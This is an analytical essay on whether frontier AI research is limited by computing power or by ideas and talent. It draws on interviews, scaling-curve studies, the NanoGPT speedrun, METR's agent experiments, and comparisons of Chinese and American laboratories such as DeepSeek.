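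Companies can often shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. The limit is what Trammell calls the serial depth of an experiment, the chain of computations that must be done one after another. Only better technology, such as faster chips, would shorten the time this chain takes. Running more experiments side by side helps a laboratory that has many separate ideas to test, but it helps much less when the laboratory needs the result of one experiment to design the next.

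Researchers already work around the delay. Douglas described running several lines of work in parallel, though this meant not concentrating on any of them, and said that the best researchers stood out for how quickly they could try experiments at small scale. Someone who can learn the same thing from a one-hour run as from a four-day run gains speed that buying more chips would not provide.

Forethought's interviews don't clearly separate a shortage of chips from experiments that take a long time to run. The report discusses run time under the heading of compute as the main bottleneck, but only some of the answers, such as the one about a backlog of runs, clearly describe too few chips. The others could describe experiments that would take just as long if every chip in the data centre were free. To separate the two, an interviewer would have to ask how long a job waited to start and how long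 it then ran.

If run time is the real limit, automation would speed progress up to a new pace and then largely stop accelerating it. Ord describes a path in which AI does more and more of the research, and each generation of models takes less time as the work moves from human speed towards machine speed. Growth accelerates during this change, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until improvements start to run out. Ord also considers whether a model could get around the limit by repeatedly rewriting the software around it without any new training. Ord thinks this could bring some improvements but is very unlikely to lead to runaway progress.

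### Dividing work among many researchers

A laboratory may also get little from extra people because it cannot divide the work among them, and its managers could easily mistake this for a shortage of compute. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that additional researchers might "just create more work for each other", such as reviewing one another's code, until the whole project slowed down.

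Douglas asked why Google could not put many more of its roughly 180,000 employees to work on Gemini if engineering was so valuable, and took its failure to do so as a sign that compute and taste were scarcer than engineering. But Douglas also said that expanding a research team is a very complex organisational problem. If that problem is what stops Google, its failure to use more engineers is not evidence that more chips would help.

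Economists usually represent such losses with the exponent λ, introduced earlier with the equation for ideas that get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for research across the whole economy. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, a tenfold increase makes it 5.6 times as fast, and adding more researchers always speeds it up further. The same work suggests a more pessimistic alternative, in which a growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so each further increase is harder to use.

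Trammell makes a stronger version of this argument for Epoch AI. In the standard models, enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast at any given moment. Trammell thinks that is implausible, because a field's tools and organisation allow only so many people or AI agents to do useful work at once. The effective amount of research is then either the labour and compute available or the amount the field can divide, coordinate and put back together, whichever is smaller. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology, and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

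Trammell thinks human research has probably seldom reached this ceiling, because the number of researchers grew slowly enough for ways of organising them to keep up. Automated research could grow much faster. If parallelisation technology improves at least as quickly as the supply of research labour and compute, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

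AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, and all of them can read the same code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to greatly raise the limit that coordination puts on research output, perhaps in one jump, but not to remove it. Nobody knows how high that limit is for AI research, and Trammell says hardly anyone has studied it. A laboratory at the limit would gain little from more researchers or chips until it found a better way to organise them.

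### How far to trust the answers

Researchers rarely pay for the chips they use, so they have little reason not to ask for more. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that "they want more GPUs". This complaint is striking at a company that designs GPUs, but Nvidia also benefits when people believe chips are scarce. Catanzaro also said the team used AI heavily in its work, so it may want some of the GPUs to run AI tools, which are a form of labour, rather than to test ideas.

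Researchers may also overrate the input they supply themselves, since those who say that talent made their project succeed are partly describing their own contribution. According to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, CSET warned that self-interest and self-importance might colour the answers. In the survey, 59 per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40 per cent expected it to drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, which researchers invent, the share rose from 31 per cent for the past decade to 53 per cent for the next.

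Company leaders also have a financial stake in the answer. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the OpenAI co-founder said that the "age of scaling" ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow. He predicted that models 100 times larger in scale would be better but not transformed. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, a small fraction of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A company in that position benefits if ideas matter more than chips, while one that has signed huge contracts for chips benefits if the reverse is true.

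Some complaints about compute arise because customers are using more chips, which leaves researchers waiting longer. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several frontier laboratories feared they had bought too little compute, in some cases because demand from users had grown faster than they expected. These complaints are genuine, but they don't show that research needs more compute than before.

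Guesses about very large changes are the least reliable, because nobody has worked with 30 fast copies of every colleague. Forethought also asked its five researchers about separate improvements, such as experiments without bugs and better use of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's answers and got an average speed-up of 14 times, while the same people's direct guesses averaged 5. One researcher's separate guesses multiply to at least 400, but that researcher's direct guess was 20. Some of the improvements overlap, and most of the guesses covered only the experimental part of a project, but a gap that large still suggests that the figures are rough impressions. Forethought found its interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

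Recent answers should count for more than old ones because the work has changed. The people in the Georgetown survey and Forethought's interviews mostly wrote their own code. In 2024, Bricken could get Anthropic's model Claude to write only small pieces of the team's software, but two years later OpenAI's staff used Codex for most of theirs. A researcher who once spent half the week programming and now spends that time waiting for runs would give a different answer, even if the laboratory had as many chips per person as before.

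## Whether better methods can be found in small experiments

How much compute research needs depends on how large an experiment must be to give a trustworthy result. If improvements found in small runs also work in large ones, clever researchers with few chips can advance the field. If improvements appear only at scale, compute limits progress, because even the best researchers need a large run to tell a good method from a bad one. Several groups have studied this by training small models with old and new methods. A public contest to train a small model quickly also provides a detailed record of what people can achieve with a few chips.

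### Fixed savings and steeper curves

Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new one needs. The gain may differ at another level of performance, so careful researchers compare the methods at many sizes and plot a scaling curve for each, which shows how error falls as training compute grows.

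Part of the error never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest usually follows a simple rule:

removable error = A × C^(−a),

where C is training compute, and A and a are constants that depend on the method. On a plot with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −a. A method that only lowers A shifts the line without tilting it. It saves the same percentage of compute in a run of any size, so one cheap test is enough to measure it. A method that raises a makes the line steeper, and its advantage grows as runs get larger. Researchers call a fixed saving scale-independent and a changing one scale-dependent.

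As computing power increases, the removable error falls proportionally faster for the Transformer than for the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and found a removable error of 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for an early Transformer, where C is the number of arithmetic operations.

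With 10^15 operations, which a modern chip can perform in a few seconds, the Transformer's removable error is 3.46. An LSTM needs about 6.5 times as many operations to match it. With 10^22 operations, the Transformer's error falls to 0.83, and an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as many to match it. The table compares the Transformer's advantage with that of a method that halves the compute needed at every size.

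| Operations with the new method | Operations without it, if it saves half | Operations for an LSTM to match the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^15 |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The Transformer's gain is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

### Where the savings since 2012 came from

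Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that reduction to particular inventions. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation.

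Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula each unit of the network applies to its input) gave 1.17, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05. The largest gains, just under 2, came from a modern optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and from rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after.

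The gains also overlapped. When the team put back four old components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A laboratory that tests its ideas one at a time and multiplies the gains could therefore overestimate their combined benefit.

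At this small size, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied that figure by published estimates of the gains from three things they had not tested: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The result was about 76, or roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

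Larger runs close most of that gap. The team trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, then extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they took as the size of a frontier run in 2023. The shares in the table are based on the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in a frontier run of 2023 | Share of the total |
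|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88 per cent of the gain. The second corrected a 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, that most extra compute should go to larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 operations, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

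A researcher with few chips could have measured most of the other changes accurately, because they barely alter the slope. The exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the version with four old components. But those changes brought only small gains, and the big gains came from two changes whose benefit grew as companies built larger training runs.

### Finding a method and profiting from it

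A method that helps most in large runs may still be easy to discover in small ones. Frontier laboratories gained the most from the Transformer, but it already had a sixfold advantage at 10^15 operations. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in slope between the two designs in three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. The Transformer's inventors didn't need a frontier-sized run either, since their smaller model matched a rival translation system with 3.3 × 10^18 operations, less than a twentieth of what the rival had taken.

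The Chinchilla correction is better evidence that research needs compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), a critic of common estimates of that progress, suggests two reasons why the correction took until 2022: the old rule did little harm until training runs became huge, and exposing the mistake took many very large runs. A clever researcher with a small budget would have had little reason to look for the mistake and no affordable way to confirm it.

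Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that compute partly replaces taste, because large runs make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten the LSTM by a factor of 100 in a frontier run, and a researcher would have needed little taste to notice. Gundlach and colleagues warn that small laboratories could reject useful methods, because some may look harmful in small models and help only in large ones.

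### Gains that shrink as models grow

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into compute-dependent ones, which do little or even harm in small runs but help greatly in large ones, and compute-independent ones, which give similar gains at any size. From published results, it estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer, which it classes as compute-dependent. The same class includes mixture-of-experts models (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention (4.8- to 7-fold), in which a model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent methods gained less. Layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and rotary position encoding each gained about 1.7-fold by the paper's estimates. The third, FlashAttention, performs about the same number of operations but finishes them two to four times faster.

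They then tested five methods with nanoGPT, a small public program for training models like GPT-2. They used each method to train two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured the gain as the number of steps the standard model needed to reach a given error, divided by the number needed with the new method.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
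|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that mainly speeds up a finished model's answers, both made the smaller model worse but didn't do much harm to the larger one. A researcher who tested them only at 50 million parameters would have dropped them. The table doesn't show either method helping, but the paper's error figures suggest that both did. In the larger model, each ended with a lower error than the standard version, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

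Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, and conclude that AI would keep improving even if computing power stopped growing. But that gain came from the smaller model and fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so the methods were not independent of scale in these tests. Two sizes are too few to predict the gain for a model a thousand times larger. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps needed to fully train the full-size nanoGPT model, and some methods may help mostly at the start of training.

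Engineers at frontier laboratories describe the same problem. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Laboratories use compute for derisking runs because of such failures.

### Long extrapolations, data and post-training

The main weakness of the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is how far it extends the curves. Epoch AI points out that the team trained LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 operations, so a frontier run is about 100,000 times larger than anything the team measured. In the team's own checks, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they made the difference in slope between the two designs 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10^16 operations. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the progress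 across that range, so their importance is more certain than the total.

The share of progress that depends on scale could be higher still. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other.

Critics also object that these experiments leave out better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured its contribution by taking one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and training models on the combinations. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because errors on different texts are not comparable. With 10^19 operations, the newest text collection gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest design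 gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two.

Testing a new way of filtering text takes only a few small training runs, so this result seems to favour people with few chips. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make many such improvements by trial and error. But the gains may not carry over to large models. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also suspect that large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

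They also warn against dismissing the newer designs. They think much of the work on model design has gone into preventing failures that occur only in very large runs, such as sudden instability or running out of memory. Byrnes describes a similar group of methods, which let models handle long documents and whose benefits are hard to express as a saving of compute. A small model may never encounter the problem such a method solves, so small experiments cannot measure its value.

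The largest omission is post-training, the later stages in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, so Forethought thinks the training behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, does badly on models below a certain size. Epoch AI agrees that such training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Researchers may have had the ideas while working with small models, but they needed large models to see that the ideas worked. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from post-training changes with compute.

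### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that has run since May 2024. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed error on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. They can change almost anything else about the training program, and each new record builds on the previous one.

In April, the evaluation group METR (2026) published a study of the first 77 records, over which 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With the help of an AI coding tool, METR rated each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. It also recorded whether contestants had imported the idea from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it.

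Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate changes, which made training about 21 times faster. All the deeper changes together contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One contestant gained 30 per cent mostly by switching to a newly released software tool. Imported ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and inventions by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the early progress therefore came from applying other people's research, and the contest's figures don't include the labour and compute that went into that research.

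Muon, a new optimiser, is the best evidence that small experiments can produce methods for large models. The Chinese developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it, and METR counts it as a breakthrough.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. One of the agents, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, unnoticed, for months. METR warns that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since many recent human contributions were similar. It also doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

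### Cheap tests and scarce ideas

In July, METR (2026) followed this up by estimating how much work and computing the records had taken. It interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them, one of whom said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They reported working an average of 24 hours on each of six records, mostly on ideas that failed. Each reported spending only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

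If their other records took as long, the two contestants worked about 600 hours, worth $90,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Compute would then be less than a tenth of the total cost. By the reasoning that links budgets to elasticities, this kind of research depends much more on talent than on computing power. METR also found that, throughout the later part of the contest, each further one per cent of speed took about 16 hours of work, even as training became twice as fast. Ideas did not seem to get harder to find over that range, though METR doubts this would last.

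The contest's design makes such a result likely. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a full training run costs about 30 cents, although contestants need several runs to tell a real improvement from chance. At that price, almost any researcher would run out of good ideas before running out of money. A laboratory that must spend millions of dollars on a run to confirm an idea could run out of money first, even if its researchers are just as inventive.

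METR had agents based on six models try to improve on a training-speed record set in March 2026, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 each. The two best models were Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made it about 1 per cent faster. These gains are roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes accounting for 50 to 60 per cent of the speedup.

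In most of these runs, 70 to 90 per cent of the money went on experiments. An agent that used its full budget could therefore spend more on chips in five days than either contestant had spent on all their records. METR thinks its set-up encouraged the agents to waste compute, so a better one might cost much less. Still, the experiment illustrates how research can change from talent-dominated to compute-dominated when labour becomes cheap.

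Newer models do better. In a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time, the AI company Prime Intellect found that Anthropic's Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record of 2,600. However, catching up with a record is easier than beating it, especially if the model has seen some of the winning ideas in its training data.

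A contest of this kind can show how quickly people or agents improve a program when tests need little computing power, but not whether their improvements work in a model thousands of times larger. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that the contest's gains were almost as large at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. This is encouraging, but 1.5 billion parameters is still far below frontier size. Some of the tricks, such as a learning rate tuned to this particular run, may suit only one size of model, and the contest's founder has said that some probably won't scale.

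The rules also hold the data fixed and exclude post-training, so contestants cannot make the improvements that may have mattered most in recent years. METR adds that the public record contains only successes. Nobody knows how many ideas failed for each one that worked, so it is unclear how heavily this research relies on trial and error.

### How fast methods improve

Scale-dependent methods also make it hard to measure the rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods. If researchers compare these models with LSTMs, efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with each larger run. If they compare them with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so they measure no progress. An estimate of algorithmic progress can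 therefore include gains that came from buying more chips.

The estimates are lower for runs of a fixed size. Gundlach calculates that efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun and earlier GPT-2 training rose about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. The earlier ablation study implies almost the same rate for runs of 10^18 operations between 2012 and 2023. Better data would raise both figures.

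Epoch AI's 2026 review of published estimates found much faster progress, with central values mostly between 3-fold and 20-fold a year and margins of error that together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Some studies fit a line to models that reached the same level of ability with less and less compute, but there are often only a few such models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that methods improve 244-million-fold a year.

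Other studies fit a statistical model to many systems at once. One of these, co-written by the review's author, assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. All the estimates also capture post-training poorly, because companies publish little about the compute it uses.

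The review nevertheless guesses that methods improve about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance of between twofold and fiftyfold. At that pace, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from the end of 2024. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. The review therefore attributes much of it to better data and to a few methods that became more valuable as training runs grew.

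These doubts affect forecasts of what automated researchers could do, which often depend on whether r, the return to research effort, is above 1. Most estimates of r assume that methods improve threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, r could be several times higher. But if much of the improvement came from larger training runs, the estimates are too high, because they count progress that depended on chips as the result of research effort. Epoch AI cannot say which correction is larger, though the review's author now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before.

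## What companies with less computing power have achieved

US export controls have produced a rough natural experiment by restricting sales of the best AI chips to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) and other Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers but far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of the Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can test how far behind they are.

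### What each regime predicts

A laboratory with few chips has smaller final training runs and can test fewer ideas. Only the second handicap helps distinguish the two regimes, so we first need to know how far behind the smaller runs alone would put the laboratory.

Redwood Research guesses that the leaders' effective compute grows 16-fold a year. At that rate, a company with the same methods but a tenth of the training compute would reach each level of ability about ten months after the leaders (ln 10 / ln 16 ≈ 0.83 years). If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the lag would be about eight months.

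The effect of testing fewer ideas depends on the output elasticity of compute. With equally good staff and a tenth of the leaders' experiment compute, a laboratory would improve its methods at half their pace if the elasticity were 0.3 (the talent-dominated regime) and at a fifth of their pace if it were 0.7 (the compute-dominated regime). On Redwood Research's figures, its lag would grow by about three months a year in the talent-dominated regime and five in the compute-dominated one, reaching 20 and 26 months respectively after three years. A wider gap in compute would make the regimes easier to tell apart, since a laboratory with a hundredth of the compute would improve its methods at a quarter of the leaders' pace in the first regime and a twenty-fifth in the second.

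These figures assume that the laboratory learns nothing from its rivals, which is plainly false.

### A tenth of the compute and a few months behind

Epoch AI calculated in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI had outspent them by even more. It guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese companies had not changed much over time.

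The gap in data centres is similar. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate its power capacity, and sales records to infer which chips it held. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. The gap in chip production is wider, as Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia.

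Chinese laboratories still train their leading models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Their supply of computing power is therefore larger than China's domestic chip production suggests, but outsiders don't know by how much.

The gap in ability looks small by comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks and the open-weight model's release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and was 93 days behind by then.

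Other measures give similar results. On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or by inadvertently training on text that contains the test's questions, so the private results are probably a better measure of the lag.

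The table compares these lags with the compute gap. The third column shows how much the leaders' effective compute grows during each lag, at 16-fold a year. The last column divides the compute gap by that figure to give the efficiency advantage that would explain the followers' position. The last row uses an estimate by DeepSeek's founder.

| Measure | Lag | Leaders' growth over the lag | Assumed compute gap | Efficiency advantage needed |
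|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | 2-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| Average on Epoch AI's index | 4 months | 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| Private benchmarks | 9 months | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.25-fold |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | 15 months | 32-fold | 20-fold | 0.6-fold |

On public benchmarks, the followers seem to get four or five times as much out of each unit of compute as the leaders do, but on private ones they get about the same. The calculation assumes that both groups use the same share of their compute for final runs and the developers of the best open-weight models have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is only roughly true.

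Estimates also disagree about whether the lag is growing. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put it at three months, one month less than the 2026 figure. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, found that it peaked just before that, at nearly ten months in December 2024, and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. Mozilla's figures also imply that open models are catching up, because the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Under either regime, the lag would have grown by several months over the past two years without copying, so the followers must be getting outside help or be unusually good at research.

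### DeepSeek's methods and chips

DeepSeek has the best claim to being unusually good at research. Two of its inventions, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), save computing resources, and Epoch AI cites them as evidence of great research taste.

A language model keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier word of a text so that it can refer back to those words as it writes. MLA compresses these numbers. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V2 model needed 93 per cent less of this memory than its previous large model and cost 42.5 per cent less to train, though much of the training saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. GRPO is a simpler way to train a model with rewards. The usual method trains a second model to predict how well the first will do, and judges each answer against that prediction. GRPO doesn't need this second model, because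 it has the first model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculates that o1, the OpenAI model that R1 followed, took ten times as many. But the final training run is a poor measure of the computing power needed to develop such a model. DeepSeek reported that the final run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 chips, which supply about 18 million chip-hours a year, so it took less than a sixth of the cluster's annual capacity. DeepSeek also had access to other chips. The journalist Lily Yu reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had a reserve of 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. DeepSeek had little computing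 power compared with OpenAI, but it had enough to run many experiments for each final run.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blames chips for the remaining gap. In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors spread online. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, could not verify it. However, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper the transcript was genuine. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reports that Liang attributed all the visible differences between the two countries, including differences in talent, to computing resources. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their compute.

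That lag is much longer than the benchmarks suggest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. Liang may have allowed for tuning to benchmarks, or for models that American companies had not yet released. If his longer estimate is right, a shortage of compute is enough to explain DeepSeek's lag, since a company with the leaders' methods and a twentieth of their compute would be about 13 months behind.

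The compute figure is also uncertain. Liang put DeepSeek's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had 50 to 125 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. DeepSeek had also received about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series. Ryan Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) finds that ratio reasonable for serving users, but estimates that matching one of Nvidia's best chips in a large training run takes eight to ten Huawei chips.

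Most of what Liang said about chips concerned the size of models rather than the pace of research. The largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text, and the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. 李 and 温 quote Liang as saying that a model of the larger size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to train, not counting any used for research. DeepSeek could not have afforded that many chips even with all of the $7 billion it had just raised.

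DeepSeek's main long-term problem is continual learning, which means getting a model to keep learning after its training ends. According to a translation by the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang said that such exploratory work needs very few chips and that "what it needs is ideas". DeepSeek was also short of good training data. It could not pay for as much human labelling as American companies, so half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Liang thought that time limited this work more than money or chips did. DeepSeek's shortage of money therefore also leaves its researchers less time for research, so comparing it with OpenAI does not isolate the effect of chips.

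Liang had a reason to stress hardware, because the investors' money would pay for it. Still, how DeepSeek works supports the view that it lacks chips more than ideas. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek's researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available.

### Learning from stronger models

Companies behind the leaders can save computing power by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller models.

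Smaller models trained on R1's answers can approach its scores in mathematics, but the smallest fall well short on harder problems. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 97.3 per cent on an easier set of problems. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and 94.3 per cent after training on R1's answers. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 and 83.9 per cent. Models trained this way may also do well on a few benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially where they have to recall facts.

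Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. The followers' apparent advantage in compute efficiency on public benchmarks is four- or fivefold, so distillation alone could account for it. Their closeness to the frontier is therefore not good evidence that clever research makes up for having fewer chips.

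Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is nearly enough. A small academic team knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, but built a rival within seven months of its release. The rival scored 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

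Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. They also move to richer companies, which Epoch AI thinks probably have the best staff because they pay much more. This also undermines the natural experiment, because if the laboratories with the most chips also have the best researchers, other companies could lag behind them because they have fewer chips or because they have weaker researchers.

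Copying still takes compute and time, though. MiniMax and Z.ai spent less than a quarter of their research and development compute on final training runs, and they could have spent most of it there if published methods and Claude's answers had been enough. Epoch AI also points out that richer companies can copy open models just as easily, and that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would still need about three months to train its own.

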